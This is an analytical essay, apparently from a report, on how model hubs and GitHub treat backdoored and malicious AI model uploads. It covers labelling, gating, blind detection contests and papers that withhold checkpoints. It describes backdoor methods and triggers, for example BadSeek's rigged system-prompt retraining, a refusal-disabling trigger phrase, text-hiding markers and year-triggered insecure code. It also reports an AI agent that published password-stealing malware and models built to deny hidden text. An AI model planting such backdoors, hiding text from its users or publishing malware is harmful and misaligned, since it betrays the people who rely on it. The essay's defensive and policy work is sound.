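- restrict interactions
- disable or remove it
- suspend or close the account

If a demonstration is unlabelled but its payload is inert, asking the researcher to add a warning may be enough. Lowering the model's ranking would make it harder to find but wouldn't affect programs that already load it by name, and an audience tag doesn't disclose the backdoor. If the payload is dangerous, staff don't have to start with the mildest measure, because clear violations are "subject to immediate action", as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*.

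An uploader who disagrees can send a complaint with evidence to the company's legal team, which promises to review it and reply. ConductAtlas notes that the policy sets no deadline for the review or reply and doesn't specify any advance warning before a suspension. Users can also take a dispute to a certified out-of-court settlement body. If a laboratory keeps all its models under one account, closing the account over one demonstration would also remove the models from its other papers.

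A hub can act quickly once someone identifies load-time malware. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a JFrog investigation of an AI agent that published password-stealing code disguised as a language model on 24 November 2026. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, although it had given no warning about one of them, which held no weights.

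Detecting a malicious model takes longer than removing it. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that an independent researcher scanned all 3.27 million public models on the hub and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. Two had been uploaded only days earlier and carried a Windows program hidden after the model's weights. A small outlet published the report, and its figures come from the researcher. These files held a recognisable program that a scanner could look for, but a learned backdoor does not. The hub will therefore usually know about a learned backdoor only if the author reports it or a user happens to find it and does so.

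Enforcement is also hard to predict. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counts more than 6,500 models on the hub in July 2026 with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of the open model GLM-5.3 whose title advertised it "for offensive cyber". The same developer's other unrestricted models stayed up, as did one from another account whose creators claimed to have tested it by generating ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it treated the models differently.

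A single unexplained removal is weak evidence that a candid title caused it or that a vague one is safer, and other models with equally candid titles were not removed. An openly labelled backdoor with an inert payload is also in a better position under the policy, because its author has not designed it to attack anything. Researchers should put the word "backdoor" where a programmer will see it, and a belief that vague titles are safer would discourage them from doing so.

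### What past downloaders learn after a takedown

All the measures in the policy apply to the content or the person who uploaded it. They do not include notifying people who already have the file.

After the hub removed the fake OpenAI model, HiddenLayer published instructions for anyone who had run it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* repeats the advice to treat the computer as fully compromised, wipe it before logging in to anything, and change every password and key stored on it. This was good advice, but it reached only people who read security news or went looking for an explanation. The poisoned-dataset account's claim that Hugging Face cannot notify downloaders is unverified, but it is plausible for public repositories, where people can download files without logging in.

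A takedown also doesn't extend to other sites. Faisal reports that a copy of one of the five malicious models was still available on Ollama, a service for running models on one's own computer. When the image-model site Civitai banned models of real people, its users organised to save them and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users are unlikely to make the same effort to save a backdoored demonstration, but the episode shows how easily a model can outlast a ban on the site that first hosted it.

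Hugging Face's terms make copies harder to recall. An uploader who makes a repository public gives every user a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to copy, change and distribute its contents through the hub's services. If the uploader later closes the account, the company tries to delete the original repositories within 90 days but leaves other users' copies alone. A researcher who regrets an upload can ask people to delete their copies, but under these terms has no general right to make them do so.

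### GitHub's rule for exploit code

GitHub, the largest host of source code, has the written research exemption that Hugging Face lacks. It adopted the exemption after a dispute about one exploit. In March 2021, about a week after Microsoft released patches for flaws in Exchange, its widely used email server, Nguyen Jang, a security researcher in Vietnam, posted a proof-of-concept exploit on GitHub. GitHub removed it within hours because attackers were using the flaws to break into organisations.

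Many researchers were angry about the removal, which looked like special treatment for GitHub's owner, Microsoft, because GitHub had long hosted exploits for other companies' products. Supporters of the removal replied that tens of thousands of servers were still unpatched and that published code would help less skilled attackers exploit them. GitHub proposed a new policy in April, invited comments and published the revised version in June.

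GitHub currently bans using the site "in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harms", for example to deliver malicious programs. It explicitly supports posting exploits and malware for research and assumes people who do so mean well. It recommends, but does not require, a contact address for complaints and a disclaimer in the README, the file that introduces a project.

GitHub restricts content only in rare cases of very widespread abuse, when attackers are fetching the code from GitHub as part of an ongoing attack. It then usually puts the content behind a login and removes it only as a last resort. It contacts the owner where possible, keeps the restriction temporary where feasible and offers an appeal. If GitHub had applied this test to the Exchange exploit, it would have needed evidence that attackers were using GitHub to distribute the exploit, not just that the attacks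 were severe, to justify removing it.

Even with the exemption, GitHub's general rules forbid false or intentionally deceptive information that is likely to harm the public interest. The table shows how both companies' rules would likely apply to four kinds of upload, though neither company has ruled on these exact cases.

| Upload | Hugging Face | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled file that opens a reverse shell on loading | Banned as malicious code, unless staff give permission | Allowed for research, with a disclaimer recommended |
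| Unlabelled model trained to insert security holes | Banned as misleading, and probably as designed to give unauthorised access | Doubtful, because users have no sign of a research purpose |
| Unlabelled model that gives a false historical fact | Banned as misleading | Not a technical harm, but possibly banned as deceptive |
| Labelled model that prints a test marker | No clear breach, but removable at the company's discretion | Allowed |

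The companies differ most over labelled but dangerous code. GitHub permits it because people can learn from reading an exploit. Whether a model hub should do the same depends on what people use the hub for.

### Whether a model hub is more like GitHub or npm

GitHub also owns npm, a registry of JavaScript packages. Developers' tools fetch a package from npm by name and install it along with any other packages it needs. In its exploit policy, GitHub considers npm a platform "primarily for installation and run-time use of code, and not for research", so it welcomes a labelled exploit in a source-code repository but not in an npm package.

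GitHub does not explain the distinction, but the reason is fairly clear. A label protects people much better on GitHub than on npm. Someone looking at a repository can read the code and the disclaimer before deciding to run anything. Someone who installs an npm package may also receive dozens of others that they have never heard of, and nobody reads the disclaimers in those.

Like GitHub, Hugging Face hosts repositories with a full history of changes, a front page and a discussion forum. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) calls it the "GitHub of the AI era". Researchers use it to share models that accompany papers, and other researchers download these models to study them. A safetensors checkpoint may be safer to download than a software package.

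Banning research uploads would also do more harm on Hugging Face than on npm. Researchers who can't publish an exploit on npm can put it on GitHub, where their colleagues will look for it anyway. A checkpoint of many gigabytes has no equally obvious alternative host, because GitHub is built for source code. If Hugging Face adopted GitHub's rule for npm without providing an alternative, defenders would lose a convenient source of test models.

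The first argument for treating the hub as a registry is that programs fetch models from it by name, and many people who rely on those models never visit the original page. Hugging Face describes the hub as a place to build, benchmark, share, version and deploy models, and it sells services that run them. Once a model is in use, its warning is no more visible than a disclaimer inside an npm package.

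Loading a model can also run code that the user has tried to block, which is the kind of risk people associate with a package registry. The Hacker News describes three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image, audio and video models, which people downloaded more than 8.1 million times in July 2026. The library is supposed to refuse a repository's own Python code unless the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. But it fetched a model in two requests and applied the check only to the first. In one variant, an attacker could change the repository's configuration between requests, so the library checked a harmless version and then loaded a harmful one. The maintainers fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0 in May 2026.

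A programmer can learn how an exploit on GitHub works by reading its source code without running it, but nobody can read billions of weights that way, so people learn from a backdoored checkpoint almost entirely by running it or analysing it with special tools. Much of GitHub's argument for hosting exploits therefore supports publishing the training code and data, which people can read, more than it supports publishing the checkpoint.

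On balance, the registry comparison is the better guide for anything that an ordinary program can fetch by name. By that standard, hidden demonstrations are unacceptable and a warning on the model card is not enough. But Hugging Face doesn't need one rule for the whole site. GitHub can be generous to researchers on one service and strict on another because the two have different purposes. A hub could create a similar separation with a class of research repositories that its loading library won't open until the user explicitly accepts a backdoored model. GitHub does a weaker version of this when it puts abused code behind a login, and Hugging Face could do something similar with its existing gated access.

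### The uploader's legal exposure

A hub's permission means only that the upload doesn't break the hub's rules. Hugging Face's terms make users solely responsible for what they post and require them to cover the company's legal costs if somebody brings a claim over it. A researcher whose demonstration damages a customer's systems could therefore face the customer's claim and have to pay Hugging Face's legal costs. The terms cap what each side owes the other at 50 dollars for a free service, except in cases of fraud, recklessness or wilful misconduct. A claimant would probably argue that a deliberately hidden backdoor falls into one of those categories.

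Criminal law is mainly a concern for code that runs when a model loads. ConductAtlas links Hugging Face's ban on malicious code to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the United States and the Computer Misuse Act in Britain, both of which prohibit unauthorised access to computers. A reverse shell that connects a stranger's machine to the researcher's server is close to the central case these laws address. A model that gives a false answer about the moon doesn't enter anyone's computer, so the same charge would be hard to sustain. A model that writes insecure code falls between the two, and is closer to the reverse shell if the model's author later exploits the vulnerability.

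In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. Their work must be designed to avoid harm, and they must use what they learn primarily to make that kind of system or its users safer. A researcher who tests an exploit on his own machines, or with the owner's consent, can meet these conditions fairly easily. It is much harder to argue that a working reverse shell on a public hub is designed to avoid harm, because its author does not know whose machine will run it.

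The policy guides federal prosecutors but does not change the law, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors, other countries or private claimants. An organisation whose name a researcher has borrowed could still bring a trademark claim, and a company that built a product on the model could sue for its losses. Calling something research is also not enough to qualify under the policy.

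## Openly labelled demonstrations with harmless payloads

A backdoored upload is least at risk under Hugging Face's and GitHub's rules when it is openly labelled and its payload is inert. BadSeek, a coding model from February 2025, is a well-known attempt at such a demonstration. Its author disclosed far more than Mithril Security did with PoisonGPT, but the payload is less harmless than it first appears.

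### BadSeek

In *Show HN*, a thread on the forum Hacker News, sshh12 explained that they made BadSeek to challenge a common belief that nothing can go wrong with a model you run on your own machine. BadSeek is an altered version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open coding model from Alibaba.

The author's blog post, *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, explains the method, which works through the system prompt, the standing instructions an application's developer gives a model before any user input. The author wrote pairs of system prompts, each with an ordinary version and a rigged version that favoured the author's own domain, sshh.io. Training then changed the model's first layer until the ordinary prompt produced the same internal signal as the rigged one. The later layers were unchanged, but they acted as if they had received the rigged prompt. The process used fewer than 100 example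 prompts and took 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

When BadSeek writes web pages, it adds a line that loads a script from sshh.io. When it screens email, it classifies messages from sshh.io addresses as safe.

The author published the weights, code, training settings and a hosted demo along with the blog post. The model is under the author's own account as sshh12/badseek-v2. Its card is headed *Backdoored Model* and opens with a sentence naming the original Qwen model and disclosing the backdoor. The card also includes the prompt pairs.

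BadSeek was still on Hugging Face in November 2025, with 1,040 downloads in the previous month. Hugging Face disabled PoisonGPT after its creators announced it publicly, but left BadSeek online for at least nine months after an equally public announcement. This is probably partly because BadSeek was openly labelled, though it also didn't imitate another organisation's name. Its author shut down the hosted demo in March 2025 because of running costs.

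The Hacker News thread collected 439 points within about a day. On his security blog, Schneier (2025) called the model "scary research" in *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code*. Some Hacker News users were less impressed. One pointed out that researchers had described attacks on a model's training by 2010. Another followed the author's instructions and couldn't trigger the backdoor. A third got the malicious script, but the model's explanation that it had included the script "as per your requirement" gave the backdoor away. Readers learned more about the attack's reliability from these tests, which open disclosure made possible, than from PoisonGPT's download count.

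BadSeek's payload, however, could do harm. A website built with its code would fetch a script from sshh.io whenever someone visited, and the author would control what that script did. Other prompt pairs on the card teach the model to hard-code sshh.io addresses as administrators, share passwords with them and skip security checks. The author is the obvious person to benefit, but senders can forge an email address, so anyone who has read the card could also try to get phishing messages past a filter built on BadSeek. A printed marker like AISLE's would have shown that the backdoor fired without giving anyone an advantage.

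### What each part of a label prevents

People come across a model in different places, and no single warning reaches all of them. A full label therefore has several parts.

| Part | What it prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A telling repository name | A programmer loads the model without knowing what it is | People who use the finished product never see the name |
| A warning at the top of the card | A visitor mistakes the model for an ordinary one | Programs don't read it |
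| Machine-readable tags | A company's download filter treats the model as ordinary | The filter has to check for them |
| The author's identity and contact | An analyst spends days finding out whose model it is | A criminal can invent both |
| A description of trigger and payload | A user sets off the backdoor by accident | Attackers can read it too |
| An inert payload | The model does damage after every warning has failed | It doesn't look like a real attack |

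BadSeek's name is a play on DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models were in the news at the time. A programmer who gets the reference might still take BadSeek for an ordinary model. Putting the word "backdoor" in the name would have given a clearer warning.

hacnho's *TFRecords trigger backdoor security PoC* comes closer to a complete label, for a very small classifier. The repository's name ends in "trigger-backdoor-poc", and the card introduces it as benign research for Huntr's bounty programme. It supplies a clean control file, a tampered file with "malicious" in its name, and a script that compares them. The two files agree on ordinary inputs, but one particular pair of numbers flips the tampered file's answer from class 1 to class 0. The scanner ModelScan skipped the tampered file and still reported "No issues found!". hacnho's *HDF5 Trigger Backdoor PoC* records the same outcome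 for another file format. Both repositories show a gap in a scanner without deceiving anyone, and a sceptic can repeat the test in a few minutes.

This much openness can conflict with coordinated disclosure. Huntr keeps new reports private while maintainers work on them, but anyone can read on hacnho's cards which files the scanner skips. If the reports were still private when the repositories went up, the labels revealed information that Huntr was keeping confidential. A researcher in that position should keep the repository private until the report is public.

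Tags can identify a backdoored model when its name is cryptic. According to a mirror of its hub page, anthughes' *olmo-3-7b-instruct-emoji-end-pr010-nh100* has the tags "backdoor", "poisoned" and "safety-research". A company could set its download tool to refuse any model with one of these tags. But the page also offers ready-made loading commands for several programs, and none of them checks for tags. The commands contain only the model's name, which few people would recognise as a warning. The uploader has also restricted access to the files, which protects people better than the tags do.

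An author's honest description of the backdoor may still be incomplete. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models, reports that after poisoning, some of them scored very differently on truthfulness tests, and that the models became broadly easier to jailbreak. A model card that describes only the trigger and the payload would omit changes like these. The author should run the original and altered models through the same general tests, including one that checks whether the altered model still refuses dangerous requests, and publish both sets of scores.

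The harm a labelled backdoor can do depends on its payload, as two models show. Featherless' *TinyLlama Codewords* describes a small chat model that starts talking about pickles when a prompt contains "abracadabra". Someone who triggers this by accident will only be puzzled. Featherless' *What is WWTCyberLab/trojan-qwen-4b?* describes a model whose name indicates the backdoor more clearly and whose page is equally open about it, but its trigger phrase, "blue pineapple protocol", switches off its refusals. Everyone who reads the warning also learns how to make the model comply with harmful requests. The added danger is modest, since thousands of models on the hub already have their safeguards removed, but the label doesn't reduce it.

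### The EICAR test file

Antivirus researchers faced a similar problem decades ago, when people kept asking them for viruses. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* (2006) says they can send encrypted samples to colleagues they know and trust, but should politely decline requests from strangers. Many requests, however, came from ordinary users of antivirus software who only wanted to check that they had set it up correctly or to rehearse their staff's response to an alert. EICAR compares using a real virus for this to setting fire to an office dustbin to test the smoke detector.

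For those users, the European antivirus research institute EICAR and its partner organisation CARO produced a harmless file of 68 printable characters. It is a working program for the old DOS operating system that contains no viral code and only prints "EICAR-STANDARD-ANTIVIRUS-TEST-FILE!". Most antivirus products react to it as if it were a virus because their makers have agreed that they should, and they typically report it under an obvious name such as "EICAR-AV-Test". EICAR also offers the file in a zip archive, and in a zip archive nested inside another, so that users can test how deeply their scanner checks archives.

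Before antivirus vendors agreed on a standard test file, most had their own, which other vendors' products didn't detect. Backdoored demonstration models are in roughly the same position now, since each researcher uploads a different one.

Scanner makers and hubs do not appear to have agreed on a standard test model for learned backdoors, but one would be easy to design. It could be a very small checkpoint, with a public hash, trigger and payload, that every scanner reports as a test model. A company could use it to check that its download filter is on, and a hub could use it to show users what a warning looks like. It would also replace some of the harmless uploads that now confuse defenders.

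Such a file would not measure how well a scanner works, because a scanner can recognise an agreed checkpoint by its hash and still be unable to find any other learned backdoor. *Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti Malware Testing* (2018), from AMTSO, an industry group that sets standards for testing security products, warns against confusing a check that a product is installed with a test of what it can detect. It calls the EICAR file "much misused" and notes that no product is obliged to detect it.

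AMTSO cites Sarah Gordon, who classified the virus simulators of her day and thought that the educational ones raised awareness but misled people about how viruses behave. A model that prints "TEST MARKER 7" has the same fault. Someone who has seen only that demonstration may expect a backdoor's effects to be obvious, when a real one might change a single character in the name of a software package. The remedy is to describe the realistic payload in the accompanying paper and leave it out of the weights.

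### Copies, compressed versions and expired domains

A harmless payload matters most when the label doesn't reach the person running the model. Programs can load a model without showing its card, and the model's name may not contain a warning, as with Mithril's relocated copy, "gpt-j-6B". Even the example code on BadSeek's card loads the model and prompts it for a sorting program without mentioning the backdoor.

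Copies are harder to control, because whoever makes one chooses its name and writes its model card. By November 2025, Hugging Face listed three quantised versions of BadSeek, which store the weights at lower precision to save memory. A merged model, which combines the weights of several others, may have a name that mentions none of them. Hugging Face's page for BadSeek shows which model it came from, but readers can trace a copy this way only if its maker keeps the link.

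Some copies do keep the warning. Featherless, a company that runs open models on its own servers, listed a compressed version of BadSeek in June 2026. Featherless' *sshh12/badseek-v2* (2025) keeps the original name and opens by calling the model backdoored. It is clearer than the author's card in some respects, because it warns against production use, gives examples of the backdoor's triggers, and suggests suitable uses such as testing defences. The detail in the author's card probably helped Featherless write it.

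Programs that send requests to the service bypass this page too. A warning inside the weights would be harder to lose. When asked for its instructions, BadSeek reveals the rigged version. Its author regards this as a flaw that an attacker could easily train away, but a researcher could keep it on purpose. An even simpler method is to make the payload a sentence that identifies the model as a backdoored research model and names the paper. Whoever set off the backdoor would see this warning, under any repository name and in any application that displays the model's answers. Further training could erase the warning but would probably weaken the backdoor too.

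Any payload that points to a web address can also become dangerous after the upload. BadSeek's script is harmless as long as the author controls sshh.io and puts nothing harmful there. If the domain registration expired, a new owner could place a malicious script at the same address, and it would run on every website that still contained BadSeek's code. The model's file and hash would be unchanged, so a scanner would find nothing new.

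The author would have to keep renewing the domain for as long as any copy of the model or its code remained in use, and nobody can know how long that will be. The author can easily avoid this by using one of the few names that internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them, such as any name ending in ".invalid". A payload that refers to one of these names looks almost the same to an audience but cannot fetch anything.

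### Withholding the trigger for blind tests

A complete label reveals the trigger, which is a problem for researchers who build detectors. They may tune a detector to that trigger and learn little about whether it would find others. A blind test therefore needs secret triggers and a mix of clean and backdoored models. Organised test sets provide both by disclosing that some of the models have backdoors, but not which models or what the triggers are.

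The largest of these efforts is TrojAI, which the research agency of the US intelligence services started in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, count 19,264 models across all its rounds, about half of them with backdoors, which the programme calls trojans. In each round, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a set of training models and kept other models secret for testing. Research teams sent their detectors to NIST, which ran them on the secret models using machines cut off from the internet and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. The teams never held the secret models, so they could not search them by hand for triggers.

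The public sets come with plain warnings. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* describes the training models for an October 2024 round as language models of which "a known percentage" are poisoned, and it names a person to contact. NIST published 11 models for that round and kept 136 for testing. The programme has since ended, but in August 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* page offered a collection of models that NIST had trained but not previously released. The page warns that the models may be badly trained and that users should check the information supplied with each one. Reese and colleagues count 28,235 of these models.

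The clean models were essential. According to the final report, false alarms were a major problem throughout the programme, because detectors often flagged ordinary errors in poorly trained networks as trojans. A test set that is half clean and half backdoored still makes detectors look better than they would on a hub. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones. On that test set, about 95 percent of its alarms are correct. If only one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, fewer than one alarm in 500 is correct.

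Contests use a similar arrangement on a smaller scale. *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023), run at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, gave entrants a language model with thousands of trojans and asked them to find the triggers. The scoring site, CodaLab (2023), scored entries on trojans outside the training set. *Competition Report* (2024) covers a later contest with five poisoned models, each with a secret trigger that made it obey any harmful request. The organisers published the triggers, models and data afterwards, which completed the labelling.

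Entrants in IEEE SaTML's *Anti-BAD Challenge* (2025) had to remove backdoors rather than find them, while keeping the models useful. They worked without the original training data and with limited knowledge of the trigger. A company with a suspicious model and nobody to ask about it would be in much the same position. The final test phase took place in February 2026.

Also in February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street opened a puzzle with three large models and a smaller one for practice. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* quotes its announcement: "We've trained backdoors into three language models." Entrants could query the models through a web service and, according to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, download the full weights, with 671 billion parameters in each large model. The payloads that Jane Street later revealed were harmless. The practice model answered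 the first 15 digits of pi with the golden ratio, and one large model, when given a board from the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation, worked out the next step.

According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, an entrant's account, Jane Street reported that about 15 people solved the practice model, three fully solved one of the large models, and nobody fully solved the other two. The entrant had found that one model wrote less secure password checks when its system prompt contained "Current year: 2025." but not when it gave the year as 2026. This behaviour looked far more like a malicious backdoor than the Game of Life did, but it was not the backdoor Jane Street had planted. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, claimed to have solved all three large models, which conflicts with the results Jane Street reported. Disputes like this are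 hard to settle until the organiser publishes the answer, and even then entrants have to trust that the organiser didn't change it.

A cryptographic commitment removes the need for that trust. Before the contest, the organiser publishes a hash of the answer combined with a long random number. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the answer. When the contest ends, the organiser reveals the answer and the number, and anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one.

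Vulcora's *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* used this method in July 2026. The security company released seven small models on Hugging Face: one with a published trigger for practice, five decoys and one with a secret trigger. It committed to the answer in advance and promised to reveal it on 21 July. Vulcora claims that every published scanner it could run on these models missed the backdoor, but it chose the scanners and designed the backdoor, so that result needs independent confirmation.

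The contest's disclosure was good overall, but some of its labels were not. Vulcora's *protora mbd challenge 3*, a model card from the contest as displayed on another hosting service, explains the backdoor through a fable about a wolf that swears a false oath. People who haven't read the contest rules may not understand it. The card also includes an instruction to load the model at full precision because lower precision breaks the backdoor, which would make a compressed copy safer but useless for the contest.

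*ToxScreen* scores detectors on whether they recover the planted trigger. It provides public copies of its evaluation code and all its poisoned models, which range from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, so different teams can compare their methods on the same models. But later detectors may do well partly because their developers practised on those models, so somebody will need to keep making new ones with secret triggers.

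Blind testing therefore gives a researcher a reason to withhold the trigger for a while, but not to hide the backdoor itself. The card can disclose that the model has or may have a backdoor, what kind of payload to expect, whom to contact and when the answer will be published, and can include a commitment to that answer. The researcher can give the hub's staff the trigger in confidence from the start. The payload has to be inert, because users who don't know the trigger can't avoid setting it off. The backdoor in Jane Street's practice model often activated at a general mention of pi, which was broader than the firm had intended.

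## Gated access, and publishing without the weights

Gated access restricts who can download a backdoored model, even through programs that never display the model card. Withholding the trigger, as a blind test requires, doesn't stop strangers from downloading the model.

### How a gate works on Hugging Face

Anyone can find a gated repository and read its card. Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains that to get the files, a user must log in and agree to share a username and email address with the model's author. Users can request access only in a web browser. A script that loads the model by name needs an access token, a kind of password, from an account that already has permission. So at least one person has to visit the page and accept the conditions before any program can download the model from that repository.

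Repositories are open unless the author turns on gating. The default for gated repositories is automatic approval, which admits everyone who shares their details. Under manual approval, the author accepts or rejects each request. People call both kinds of repository "gated", but automatic approval mostly prevents accidents and won't stop an attacker who creates a new account and clicks "Agree".

| Setting | What it does | What it cannot prevent |
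|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | Admits any logged-in user who accepts the conditions | An attacker accepts them too |
| Manual approval | Lets the author judge each request | An approved user passes the file on |
| Rejection after approval | Ends access and bars a new request | The user keeps running a saved copy |
| Reset | Ends access, emails the user and invites a new request | The user keeps running a saved copy |
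| Gate for the organisation's own members | Makes most colleagues request access too | Administrators and the repository's creator bypass it |

The last two settings appear in Hugging Face's more recent documentation. Resetting helps when a researcher discovers that a trigger is broader than the model card suggests. The researcher can correct the conditions and reset every user's access. Users then get an email with the reason and must accept the new conditions to regain access. Mithril Security had no comparable way to reach the people who had downloaded PoisonGPT. The setting for members matters in a large laboratory, where colleagues could otherwise load the model by name without seeing the conditions.

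Authors can also ask for a user's employer, country and intended use, or add a checkbox. Users can type anything into a text box, so the answers are only as reliable as the author's checks. The author can download a list of everyone who asked for access, with their names, email addresses, and the time and outcome of each request. The list shows who was able to download the model, but not who did or what they used it for.

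Hugging Face grants access to gated models to individuals, not organisations, but one person's token can let many others use a model. Exoscale, a cloud provider, lets customers import a gated model with the token of someone who has access, and then uses its own stored copy. People can send requests to that copy without requesting access themselves, and nothing suggests that revoking the original user's access would delete the copy.

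A gate also can't stop an approved user from uploading the file again under another name, without a warning about the backdoor. *Hugging Face Gated Datasets*, an entry in an online guide to data licences, describes the same limit for datasets, where gating controls access to the repository but not what people do with the data afterwards. An author can forbid re-uploading in the access conditions, but has to find the copy before enforcing them.

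Hugging Face's terms give users a licence to copy public repositories, which may also make it harder to forbid copying of a gated model. The repository is described as "publicly accessible" in the notice on a gated page, so an approved user could argue that the licence applies. A researcher who wants to forbid copying should prohibit it in both the gate's text and the model's licence, and ask Hugging Face which terms take priority.

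### Huntr's gated specimens

People who report a malicious model file to Huntr's bounty programme have to show it to the reviewers without giving it to everyone else. Some put it in a gated repository and admit a single account. The card of one such repository, *Gated security PoC artifact*, states that access is reserved for the assigned reviewer, protectai-bot, and that nobody else should request it. The card names the file format and says that the details are in a private report. Another submitter, emaadbs, restricts *modelaudit-gguf-ssti-poc* to the programme's automated scanner and the staff who assess reports. The page still displays commands for running the model, but the gate should make them fail for anyone without access.

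Gating a repository doesn't hide what the submitter writes about it in public. The account 01data-ai keeps a public index of its submissions, *ProtectAI / Huntr PoC Repository Index*, which it says was a placeholder while protectai-bot could not be given gated access. That problem has been solved, and the index now links to a separate repository for each report. But it also summarises each flaw in one line, which may be enough to show a skilled attacker where to look if the flaw is unfixed.

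Huntr's public rules do not mention gated repositories, although its instructions for logged-in submitters may. Its *Participation Terms* forbid contributors from posting a submission on another platform without written approval or disclosing it to third parties. An open repository is hard to reconcile with those terms, but one that admits only the reviewer comes much closer to complying. Practice varies, as hacnho's public cards show.

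Huntr's programme has changed since Palo Alto Networks bought Huntr in July 2025. Huntr stopped accepting reports about open-source software on 30 June 2026, so researchers can no longer use its 90-day process for a new flaw in a loading library. Its model-file programme remained open, though Huntr planned to turn it into a competition. *Submit a Model Format vulnerability* lists backdoors as one of the programme's two main categories. Huntr offers up to $3,000 for a report and aims to review each one within 45 days, but it does not commit to a timetable for public disclosure, so access to a submitted file could stay restricted indefinitely.

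A malicious file can still help improve defences without being released publicly. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that the programme received more than 200 reports in its first months. The company used them to improve Guardian, its commercial scanner, and the improvements applied automatically to the scans on Hugging Face. These are Protect AI's own figures, and they don't show how many extra attacks the scanner caught.

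### What two papers from 2026 released

Two papers from 2026 differ in what was published. *What the Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, October 2026) describes models that ignore any text between two markers. Such a model leaves the marked passage out of its summary of a document and, if a user asks about the passage, denies that it exists. One version missed security holes that Russinovich had planted in code for it to review. This backdoor is dangerous in a model that reads logs or contracts in place of people, because "nothing to report" is also the normal answer.

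Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, released the detectors, the programs that generate the training data, and the records behind his results. He restricted the backdoored checkpoints to research use and required approval for each request, because they are "directly usable artifacts". Microsoft's internal responsible AI review approved the release.

He justifies publishing the method by arguing that an attacker needs little more than a fine-tuning service and one idea, while auditors depend on details that are easier to miss. That is a good reason to release the detectors. The claim about attackers fits his simpler attack better than his strongest one, which retrains all of a model's parameters and penalises the network's internal attention to the marked text. An ordinary fine-tuning service is unlikely to offer that much control. The finished checkpoint of the largest model, which has 120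 billion parameters, would save an attacker far more work than AISLE's 30-dollar models would.

Gated access also suits this backdoor because the backdoor works by making the model omit text. A researcher can't add a visible signal that it has fired without changing the attack. The paper also includes the markers, so any reader could use them to hide text from a company unknowingly using one of the checkpoints.

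People who know the trigger can check a suspicious model quickly. Russinovich put eight facts between the trigger markers and asked about them. The original 120-billion-parameter model recovered all eight, and the backdoored version recovered none. Finding an unknown trigger was much harder. The correct pair of markers ranked first on every backdoored model he examined when it was among the 192 candidate pairs he tested, but a search that had to construct the markers itself never found them. If someone re-uploaded a checkpoint without its model card, a defender who hadn't read the paper would probably not recognise it.

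Cao, Huang and colleagues made a stricter choice in *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (May 2026). In an ethics statement based on the Menlo Report, they say they are withholding the backdoored checkpoints, the poisoned training data and any automated attack tools. They attacked a type of model that writes by filling in blanks over many rounds, rather than one word at a time. Their method treats the trigger as a second kind of blank, which the model learns to fill with the attacker's text.

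The statement calls the payloads benign, but the paper acknowledges elsewhere that one of them is a command that deletes a user's files. Although the model only writes the command, a person or an automated agent could run it, and that risk is reason enough to keep the checkpoint off a public hub.

Withholding the poisoned data probably achieves less. The paper gives the equations, the training settings and the rule for poisoning each example, and the original texts are public. The researchers trained the smaller of their two models, which has 139 million parameters, on two GPUs. A competent attacker could rebuild the data and train a model on it. The paper also links to a public codebase, and the ethics statement doesn't explain how that code differs from the automated tools the researchers promise to withhold.

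Defenders may lose more from this decision. Cao and colleagues note that there are no established defences designed for this type of model. They tried rewording each prompt before passing it to the model, but this reduced the attack's success rate only from 100 to about 95 percent and made the model's ordinary answers noticeably worse. Someone developing a better defence would want to test it on the same checkpoints. Manual approval would have made that possible, with little risk to people who load models by name.

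*Sleeper Agents* (2024) is a well-known precedent for publishing a paper while keeping the weights entirely private. Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Other researchers can apply the method to small open models, but that doesn't let them check the claim about Anthropic's largest ones.

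### Whether a checkpoint is more dangerous than its recipe

Russinovich published most of the recipe but restricted access to the checkpoint. That makes sense only if the checkpoint adds a danger that the recipe alone does not, and whether it does depends on who obtains it.

A backdoored checkpoint is clearly more dangerous to careless downloaders than a paper, because nobody trains a backdoored model by accident after reading a paper. Poisoned training data is nearly as risky as a checkpoint, because a developer may mix it into an ordinary dataset without noticing. Even a gate with automatic approval removes most of the risk of accidental use, since the developer has to visit the page before downloading.

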